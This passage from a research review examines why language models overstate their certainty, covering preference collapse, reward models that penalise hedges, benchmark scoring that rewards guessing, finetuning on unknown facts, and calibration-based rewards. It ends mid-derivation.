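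### The wording changes at another stage

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study of deployed models examined hedges and boosters, which neither of these studies did, by giving the same prompts to earlier stages of two model families. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers both used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained on human preferences used more boosters than hedges. LLaMA 2 models also changed from hedges to boosters between the base and chat versions, but comparing those versions doesn't reveal which training stage was responsible.

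Sharpening alone can't explain this reversal, because it exaggerates whatever a model already favors. These base models favored hedges, so sharpening should have made the assistants hedge even more. Something in preference training must have favored confident wording over hedges.

This is the best evidence against the simplest form of inheritance, in which models sound certain because people write that way. But it comes from old models, and the training stages can be separated in only one model family. The GPT-3 versions were also separate releases that may have differed in more than their final training. The counts also don't show that the base models hedged in the right places. The small base models that Chen and colleagues tested hedged about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

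### Why the probabilities become too high

The best-supported explanation for the change in token probabilities is preference collapse, which Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. As a model learns to produce the answers people prefer, it assigns most of its probability to a single answer and little to alternatives that might be right.

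A small calculation shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and these match their chances of being right. If the model draws its answers in those proportions, it will be right

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%

of the time. If it always gives its favorite, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the favorite's probability toward 100%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

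In that case, the 100% measures how often the model will give the answer and no longer how likely the answer is to be right. A person who is 60% sure of an answer and may give only one will also give the same one every time, and that doesn't make her overconfident. Whether the model is overconfident in any further sense depends on the confidence it states when asked. This would explain how Tian and colleagues could find stated confidence more informative than repeated samples of a model's answers.

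If collapse is the main cause, the lost calibration should be easy to recover, and to a large extent it is. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a temperature that made a post-trained model's probabilities resemble a base model's on questions where both gave the same answer. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It reduced the calibration error of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on examples and preferences from 0.252 to 0.054. It also reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.212 to 0.070, although the base model used for comparison was a small one from a different company.

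A single temperature does not always restore calibration. In a Llama 3.1 8B model that Xiao and colleagues tested after preference training, it only reduced the error from 0.195 to 0.113. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that preference training distorts some predictions more than others. They improved on earlier methods by predicting a separate temperature for each token. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the final layer of a post-trained model to that of its base model. The resulting probabilities were nearly as well calibrated as the base model's own, so information about uncertainty remains in the network after post-training, even where the output no longer reflects it.

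Preference collapse can't explain the damage that Tan and colleagues found after imitation alone, since that stage has no preferences or rewards. They mention another possible cause, from Wang and colleagues (2025), which is that the example answers overlap with what the model already knows. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a familiar question a probability of 90%. The example gives the same answer, so training pushes the probability toward 100% without teaching the model a new fact. After thousands of such examples, the model may learn that its first choice is always right and apply this to questions it can't answer. This account is plausible and would be a form of borrowed certainty, but the OLMo 2 results don't test it. One could test it by training one copy of a base model only on familiar facts and another only on unfamiliar facts, then comparing their confidence on a third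 set.

In the June 2026 study, the chat format accounts for about 3 of the 16 points by which token probabilities rose, the smallest share of any factor. It matters more for stated confidence, because it marks which answers the model should treat as its own.

### What post-training did not create

Excess certainty in token probabilities mostly appears after pretraining, and so does the preference for boosters over hedges, as far as evidence from older models shows. Base models, however, already state confidence percentages that bear little relation to the truth. Post-training may raise or lower this error, depending on the model and the method.

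Base models are also reluctant to choose "none of the above", which looks like overconfidence and cannot come from preference training. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option much too rarely. Adding up to 20 solved examples to the prompt did not fix the problem. One possible reason is that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in the exams that people write. If so, the model learned an accurate expectation about exams and applied it where it no longer held, rather than copying overconfidence from human writers.

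The line between base models and post-trained models is also less clear than it was in 2022, because developers now include instructions and machine-written answers in pretraining data. A recent base model that states "95%" too readily may have learned this from an older assistant's answers. None of the six base models in the June 2026 study has fully public training text, so nobody outside the companies can check how much of the error in their stated confidence comes from human writing.

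## What human raters and graded tests reward

In the GPT-3 family, boosters (words that express certainty) became more common than hedges (words that express doubt) only after training on human preferences, which suggests that people's judgments contributed to the change. If raters prefer confident answers, the reward model could learn that preference and pass it on to the assistant, even if the training text contained no overstatement. Graded tests can have a similar influence, because developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores.

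### Hedges in the answers raters rejected

For their 2024 study of deployed models, Zhou and colleagues searched four public collections of preference data for hedges and boosters. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters did not favor emphatic certainty. If anything, they favored texts with neither hedges nor boosters.

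Raters only slightly disfavored hedged texts. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. If the 9% is in percentage points, raters still chose the hedged text in about 45 of every 100 comparisons with a plain one.

Even this small gap may reflect a preference for accuracy rather than a dislike of doubt. Hedged answers are wrong more often, at least among the deployed models' answers in the same study, so raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more hedged texts. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pairs of answers that make the same claim with and without a hedge. One of the four collections is also synthetic, judging by its name, so some of the choices may not be human.

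*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why models sound sure, makes the much stronger claim that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and reward fluent confidence. It offers no new data, and a half-percentage-point difference in how often hedges appear is weak evidence for that claim.

### From a small gap to a large penalty

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these four collections. They had it score replies to questions about national capitals, with 30 common openings such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty scored 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty scored −1.86.

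A model trained on such scores should avoid markers, especially hedges, and most of the assistants in the same study behaved this way.

Reward models usually learn their scores from a formula that turns a difference in score into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The gap between plain and hedged replies is 5.89 points, which corresponds to a rater who prefers the plain reply 99.7% of the time. A preference of about 55%, like the one in the data, corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 points. If OpenAssistant used the formula behind these percentages, its reward model greatly exaggerated the slight preference in the data.

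Part of the reason may be that the raters compared longer texts that differed in many ways, while the replies about capitals differed only in their wording. A hedge is also a real flaw in an answer to an easy question. A later study of the same reward model found a much weaker bias, so the 99.7% depends heavily on the test.

### Newer reward models

That study is by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on four sets of questions. They scored each answer both as a flat statement and after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four possible replies in this order:

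right and flat ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and flat.

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, which reversed the bottom two places in the order. The table averages the results over the four sets.

| Reward model | Wrong answer scored higher with a hedge | Hedged right answer beat a flat wrong one | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
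|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9 points |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 points |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 13% | 53% | 23 points |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 52% | 23 points |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 46% | 27 points |

The last model led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time. Without hedges, it scored the right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time. Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered this to 46%, which is below chance.

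Better reward models have not solved the problem. The newer models lost more accuracy than the old one, though the old one had little to lose because its accuracy was about chance even without hedges.

Only one of the twenty combinations of model and question set went against the pattern. On PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable, the Allen AI model scored hedged wrong answers higher 63% of the time. Its preference also depended on whether it could identify the right answer. When it could, it scored the unhedged version of that answer higher in 85% of cases, and when it couldn't, it scored the hedged version higher in 76%. A reward model can therefore favor hedging roughly where it is warranted, though Fein and colleagues don't explain why this one did so on only one question set.

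They also removed from each model's internal activity the single direction that best separated hedged answers from unhedged ones. This nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from hedging. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the bias against hedges was evidently not helping the models judge quality.

These results are stronger evidence than the counts in the preference data, because the answer stays the same and only the hedge changes. But they come from testing only one, rather heavy hedge, and a lighter one such as "probably" might lower the score less. Fein and colleagues also didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so their results don't show how much of the bias reaches a finished product.

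### High confidence scores

Reward models also favor responses that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses in which one was marked as better and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. Between two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently favored the one with a score from 7 to 10 over the one with a score from 0 to 3, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the models picked the worse response far more often than before the scores were added.

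Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why the assistants they tested stated higher confidence after preference training, and they propose a remedy. A weakness of their diagnosis is that a rejected response isn't necessarily wrong. In their own example, a reasonable paragraph on how to clean a car was rejected only because another response was better, so a confidence of 9 out of 10 might be fair for it.

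Fein and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the level that reward models scored highest tracked correctness. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, 0.18 or less for three of the five, and zero for OpenAssistant's. Rewards from the better models therefore depended somewhat on whether the confidence was justified, but for most models they barely did.

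Preference data rarely contain confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so it is unclear how raters could have taught reward models to favor high ones. But a reward model usually starts as a language model, and may have learned from ordinary text that high ratings go with good things. If so, some of the bias that reaches assistants through reward models comes from training text. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing reward models built on different training text but trained on the same preferences.

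### Why a rater might mark down doubt

A rater who can't check an answer has good reason to treat a hedge as a warning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept each turn of an AI worker. Hedges worked as they should when the researchers added them to all the incorrect turns and no others. People accepted 34% of the incorrect turns instead of 59%, and their treatment of the correct turns didn't change significantly.

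When the system's own uncertainty determined the hedges instead, some correct turns were hedged, and people's ratings of how likely those turns were to be correct fell from 82 to 59 out of 100. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong turns that had no hedge (62%, up from 56%).

If raters treat hedging as a sign of a weaker answer, a hedge makes a right answer look worse than it is. A hedge on a wrong answer deserves credit, but raters can give that credit only if they find out that the answer is wrong. Unless raters check the facts, hedging therefore tends to lose points whether the answer is right or wrong.

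Developers also have a reason to penalize hedging deliberately, because a model can avoid being wrong by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, includes a penalty for excessive hedging. Longer captions are allowed more hedges, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.9, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty depends on the number of hedges and not on whether they were warranted. A caption that hedged most of its claims because the picture was blurry would lose reward even if every hedge was justified.

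Raters pass on how people react to other people's doubt, which is a different human habit from overstating one's own certainty. They can do this without being overconfident about what they know.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Tests with an answer key don't depend on a rater's taste, but most of them reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. "I don't know" always scores zero, but at least one of the possible answers has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

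"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests, including the science questions of GPQA and the programming tasks of SWE-bench. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than an otherwise fair answer that contains invented facts.

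In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues show how this affects a ranking by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
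| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores higher than the more cautious model, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of L points per error, the cautious model would score 22 − 26L and o4-mini would score 24 − 75L. These scores are equal when L = 2/49, so deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would put the cautious model ahead.

### How large a penalty has to be

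Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A test-taker whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from giving it. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for the 75% threshold.) On a four-option test, a penalty of a third of a point makes a blind guess worth zero points on average.

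If a right answer earns 1 point, a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores an average of 0.003 points with no penalty for wrong answers and −0.995 with a 1-point penalty. A model that gives its guess such a low probability should decline to answer under that penalty. But the penalty does not show how likely an answer is to be right. A model that puts its chance of being right at 90% when the real chance is 60% will still answer under a 3-point penalty and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

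Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75, and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

### A trial with announced penalties

Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that test questions should state the scoring rule. They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score without and with the safeguard.

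| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not announced | Penalty of 1, announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The safeguard helped every model when scoring included a penalty, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it.

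Announcing the penalty improved all four scores even without the safeguard. Some of the guessing therefore depends on the scoring rules the model infers, and an instruction can reduce it but not eliminate it. The models were still overconfident when told the exact penalty for an error. When that penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

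Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when they tell the model that errors carry no penalty. But in that condition they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, which makes the result less impressive.

### What grading can and can't explain

The incentive to guess is clear, but its effect on finished models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. That is very likely true, but the trial shows only which scoring rules would favor a safeguard, not that the usual rules made the models guess.

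The same table shows that the paper's remark that language models are "always in exam mode" is too strong. Subtracting the second column from the first gives each model's error rate, and the questions it got neither right nor wrong are the ones it declined. Without the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%, Grok 4 about 4%, GPT-5 about 7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. When the instructions removed the penalty for wrong answers, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had declined questions on which it could have earned points. All four developers compete on much the same leaderboards, so a developer can evidently resist that pressure if it wants to.

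Grading also explains less about why models sound certain than about why they guess. Most of the ten tests check only a final choice, a number or a working program, so "I think it's C" should earn as much as "C". The tests therefore don't explain why assistants would state their guesses flatly, but reward models that mark down hedges might. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out phrases like "I would guess", and they would like tests to cover them.

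Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy won't make the problem disappear, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, and searching the web doesn't help when the search fails. They also raise a more practical objection themselves, that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

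The incentive also has a human origin, since many of these tests imitate school exams, where students bluff for the same reason. To discourage bluffing, some national exams in India deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. People also learn outside school that confident mistakes are embarrassing, but a model judged mainly by exams may never learn this.

### Changes in test design

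Some test designers knew before 2025 that scoring only accuracy rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers and describes the ideal model as one that gets many right and few wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that others often quote only its accuracy figure. The more recent net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a similar but adjustable penalty for wrong answers in its training reward.

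Kalai and colleagues want to change how popular tests are scored, because developers can ignore new tests for invented facts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep existing scores and add a calibration score beside each one, and they ask reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method. The proposals are compatible, but a penalty for wrong answers changes which model scores highest, while a calibration score matters only if people read it.

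## Changing the text and examples a model learns from

If models learn to overstate certainty from their training text, changing that text should change how much they overstate it. Developers can change the pretraining corpus or the example answers that a base model imitates afterward. A new corpus requires training a model from scratch, so most experiments have changed only the examples.

### A corpus with doubt written into it

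SYNTH, the artificial corpus behind *It's All Training*, is the main attempt to include expressions of doubt in pretraining text. Its developers used language models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A question written from a passage always has an answer in that passage, so a corpus of only such questions would contain no examples of not knowing. The developers therefore made 20% of the questions absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable as asked, so that the right response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The reasoning before each answer uses a shorthand with symbols for certain and uncertain claims.

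The developers trained four models on SYNTH, with no separate post-training, and asked the models what they knew about Wikipedia subjects. Another model split each response into individual claims and checked them against the subject's article. The developers then compared responses whose reasoning contained mostly "certain" symbols with those whose reasoning contained mostly "uncertain" ones.

| Parameters | Claims supported, mostly "certain" | Claims supported, mostly "uncertain" |
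|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 321 million | 35% | 25% |
| 594 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 50% | 41% |

The symbols predicted accuracy in every model except the smallest, but the gap doesn't grow steadily with size, and each row comes from a single training run. The score counts a claim as unsupported if the article neither confirms nor contradicts it, so some "uncertain" responses may have been vaguer or more obscure rather than more often false. All four models made fewer claims when the "uncertain" symbols dominated, including the smallest, whose average fell from 11.7 to 10.6.

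The largest model also declined more often when it hadn't learned about a subject, declining to describe 20% of the subjects in its corpus and 67% of a set of subjects with no article there. OLMoE, a model with the same number of active parameters that learned mostly from the web, declined 1% and 7% respectively. When the SYNTH model did describe one of the missing subjects, 38% of the claims that could be checked against the subject's article were false, so it didn't always decline when it lacked knowledge.

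These results don't show which part of SYNTH was responsible. SYNTH differs from web text in subject, style and format as well as in its refusals and symbols. The developers trained models of the same design on Wikipedia and on educational documents, but compared them only on test accuracy. They also retrained the 594-million-parameter model without the reasoning, which removed the symbols too but kept the refusals. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 43% to 34%, while its recall of facts hardly changed. No version differs only in its markers of certainty, or only in its refusals.

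It is also odd that the symbols worked at all. The model that wrote the reasoning was given the Wikipedia passage and had learned the style from examples by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its symbols could not reflect what a much smaller model would later remember. The symbols may have been informative because the model used "uncertain" mostly for obscure or disputed matters, which small models also tend to get wrong. In any case, the models learned these habits from other models, so SYNTH provides little evidence about what they would learn from text written by people.

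### No controlled test on ordinary text

Nobody seems to have published the simplest experiment, which would take ordinary pretraining text, change only how certain it sounds, and train one model on each version. The closest test, by Kissling and colleagues, added "possibly" to statements in the input of already trained models rather than in their training text.

Developers may already be changing how certain pretraining text sounds without measuring the effect. *It's All Training* notes that many recent models learned partly from text that language models had rephrased. According to *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), language models tend to raise the certainty of a text when they rewrite it, even if the rewriting is meant to preserve its meaning. That study did not examine pretraining corpora, but if rephrasing web pages has the same effect, newer models inherit some of their certainty from the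 rephrasing rather than from what people originally wrote.

### Labels based on the model's own record

Researchers have changed example answers much more often. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) studied BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook had trained to imitate human conversation, mostly from Reddit. BlenderBot had no preference training, so its habits can help show what a model inherits from human text.

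BlenderBot got only about 5% of trivia questions right. It sounded confident in 28% of its answers, but only 14% of those were right, so it was badly overconfident when it sounded sure. In another 70%, it expressed doubt or said it didn't know. The overall figures imply that fewer than 2% of its less confident answers were right. Imitating people had therefore given it plenty of hedges, which tended to accompany worse answers.

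To fix this, Mielke and colleagues trained a small network to predict from BlenderBot's internal activity whether an answer was right. They also finetuned the chatbot to reword an answer at a requested level of confidence, and asked for confident wording only when the predicted chance of being right was above 37.5%. The share of confident answers that were right rose to 39%. But the chatbot sounded confident in only 72 of 3,793 answers, down from 1,062, so it hedged most of its right answers too. Some of the improvement came from sounding confident less often. When the researchers asked for doubtful wording every time, 22% of the few answers that still sounded confident were right.

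In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans put confidence levels into the training examples. They had GPT-3 answer arithmetic questions and labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, they labeled every answer of that type "30%". Labels based on human confidence would have been wrong, because GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on problems like 2 × 3 × 7.

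"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to about 10,000 additions and subtractions, then tested it on other kinds of problems. What it had learned carried over to only some of these. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, chosen to suit the training questions. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 did no better than this baseline (0.155 against 0.153).

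The researchers also tried verbal labels. Meaningless names for the five levels of confidence worked slightly better than words like "lowest" and "medium", so GPT-3 apparently didn't benefit from the words' ordinary meanings and had to learn what each label meant for its own answers.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to general questions. They asked a model every question in a training set once, then added "I am sure" to the example if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, they ranked the model's answers by confidence and scored how consistently right answers ranked above wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary finetuning on the same questions.

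| Model | MMLU, familiar subjects | MMLU, new subjects | ParaRel, familiar subjects | ParaRel, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 25 / 24 | 25 / 26 | 93 / 93 | 69 / 68 |
| LLaMA 7B | 59 / 58 | 69 / 66 | 94 / 93 | 75 / 78 |
| LLaMA 13B | 69 / 52 | 77 / 67 | 94 / 94 | 77 / 64 |

(Each cell gives R-Tuning first and ordinary finetuning second; "familiar" means the subject appeared in training.) Only the largest model improved much, and its advantage is partly due to how badly it did after ordinary finetuning. The score also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure confidence alone.

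In a variant, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and labeled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", without checking whether any answer was right. This generally worked even better, so disagreement among a model's own answers can be used to choose which training examples should express doubt.

Longer responses need labels for individual claims, because a model's confidence can vary from one claim to the next. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls a response faithful if the wording of each claim matches the model's own confidence in it. For example, a model that is confident about Barack Obama's profession but not his year of birth should state the profession plainly and hedge the year. *UNCLE* (2025) compares ways of teaching models to do this, including a simple instruction to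 hedge, prompts that pair a certain answer with a hedged one, and finetuning.

### Why extra hedges are not enough

A developer could more easily add "I think" to the example answers without checking which questions the model can answer correctly. The model's answers would then sound less certain, but the hedges would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Readers take a plain statement to mean 95% confidence and a hedged one to mean 50%. The developer wants to hedge 40 of the answers and can choose them at random or pick the ones the model is least likely to know.

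| | Plain answers right | Hedged answers right | Average overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 60 of 100 (60%) | – | 35 points | 0.50 |
| 40 hedges at random | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 17 points | 0.50 |
| 40 hedges where knowledge is weak | 52 of 60 (87%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 17 points | 0.83 |

Random hedges halve the average overconfidence, but statements without a hedge are still right only 60% of the time, and readers still take them as nearly certain. A developer who looked only at the average would mistakenly think the hedges had worked.

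Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran almost exactly this comparison with three finetuned copies of Llama 2 7B. They first measured how familiar each trivia question was to the base model by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. They trained one copy to give the right answer to every question, and another to give the right answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. They trained the third to answer "I don't know" as often as the second, but on randomly chosen questions.

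On new questions, the copy trained with matched labels answered "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. The copy trained with random labels gave that answer about equally often regardless of familiarity. The copy trained only on right answers gave more wrong answers as familiarity fell. All three were trained on the same questions, and the first two were trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, so the difference between those two came from which questions had that answer.

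Log loss explains why. If "I don't know" is the answer in a random 30% of the examples, the best prediction for any question is a 30% chance of "I don't know", and an internal signal of whether the question is familiar can't improve it. If the phrase appears only on unfamiliar questions, the model can lower its loss by using whatever internal signal separates them from familiar ones. Hedges in ordinary text depend on what the writers knew, or on something unrelated to knowledge, such as the courtly humility that Chen and colleagues found in their Classical Chinese model.

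### What a model learns from answers it can't know

Kang and colleagues explain the wrong answers in the same way. When a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Its best blind guess is the distribution P that minimizes

Σ loss(P, target answer), summed over the unfamiliar examples.

Under log loss, P is the mix of target answers in those examples. To test this, the researchers finetuned a copy on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions, and among all four letters for familiar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the copy's probabilities moved toward 50% B and 50% C. By the same reasoning, a model trained on flat statements of facts it doesn't know will respond to an unfamiliar question with a flat statement.

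Learning unfamiliar facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested each of their questions 170 times on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm if training stopped early. With longer training, test accuracy closely followed

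accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, as shares of the training set. In the extreme case, a copy learned only unknown facts. Its accuracy on other questions, which the base model had reliably answered correctly, fell from 96% when training stopped early to 56% when it continued to the end.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" kept longer training from lowering the accuracy of the answers the model chose to give. In a training set where half the questions were unknown, it also cut wrong answers on the test from 57 per 100 questions to 22, though right answers fell from 43 to 36.

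Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for, because accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the training set. A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. The researchers taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. If a habit of guessing had caused the damage, both kinds of name should have produced it. With a million facts, the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes never cut it by more than 4. The new facts seem to have overwritten similar old ones.

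*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which also suggests that new facts interfere with what a model already knows.

Kaplan and colleagues make a good case about forgetting, but they tested only questions that the model could originally answer. A model that had started guessing about unfamiliar places could still answer correctly about Milan. Learning to guess about random codes also might not change how the model treats real names. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, who measured how models respond to unfamiliar questions. Neither group measured how confident the wrong answers were. Testing whether finetuning on familiar facts raises confidence would require training separate copies of a model on familiar and unfamiliar facts. Gekhman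 and colleagues did this, but they reported only accuracy.

### Fitting the examples to the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, brought these experiments closer to how developers build assistants. They took 3,468 volunteer-written conversations from OpenAssistant and split the responses into single claims. To test whether the base model Qwen3 4B knew a claim, they asked it five questions about the claim, twice each. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this test, the model knew 79% of the factual claims. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the responses without the unknown claims, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little of it remained.

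In their most careful comparison, the researchers varied only which claims stayed in the finetuning examples. Each version had the same questions, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked the finetuned models for 500 short biographies.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported, when it answered | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
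| 100% | 214 | 52% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 40% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained purely on known claims refused often. A likely reason is that its training set contained refusals on things the model didn't know and no confident answers about such things. The other two sets mixed refusals with answers on similar subjects that were full of facts the model didn't know. The set in which half the claims were unknown was about as harmful as the set in which all were. The remaining difference between the sets is that the answers with only known claims were somewhat longer.

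This is the most direct evidence for borrowed certainty at the imitation stage. The volunteers may well have known what they wrote, or looked it up, but the model could not do either. The model can learn to answer questions it should decline even if no volunteer overstated anything. Checking the facts doesn't solve this problem. Becker and colleagues also trained a model on its own earlier answers after removing every claim that Wikipedia didn't support. It declined only 6 biographies, and 42% of its claims were supported. They counted refusals and false claims rather than hedges, so their results don't show whether the remaining claims were worded with suitable caution.

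Across three sets of trick questions, the model trained on the rewritten conversations refused more of the questions that had no answer, but also more of those that had one. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, which require little factual knowledge. Another approach is to change how strongly each example affects the model. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that replace the single correct token with a spread of probabilities, so that training doesn't push the model toward 100% confidence in facts it has barely learned.

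Some developers already choose examples with the model's knowledge in mind, as Gekhman and colleagues note Meta did for Llama 3. Later training can also change how often a model declines to answer. Becker and colleagues gave the same biography test to the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B after each stage of its post-training. It declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies after imitating examples, 200 after preference training and 229 after training with rewards for checkable answers. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%.

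## Training models with rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can score a model's own attempts and reward it for justified confidence, instead of choosing better examples for it to imitate. The usual reward for checkable answers gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score unless developers add a penalty for inaccurate confidence.

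### Why an honest number earns the most

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence the model states. Then

reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

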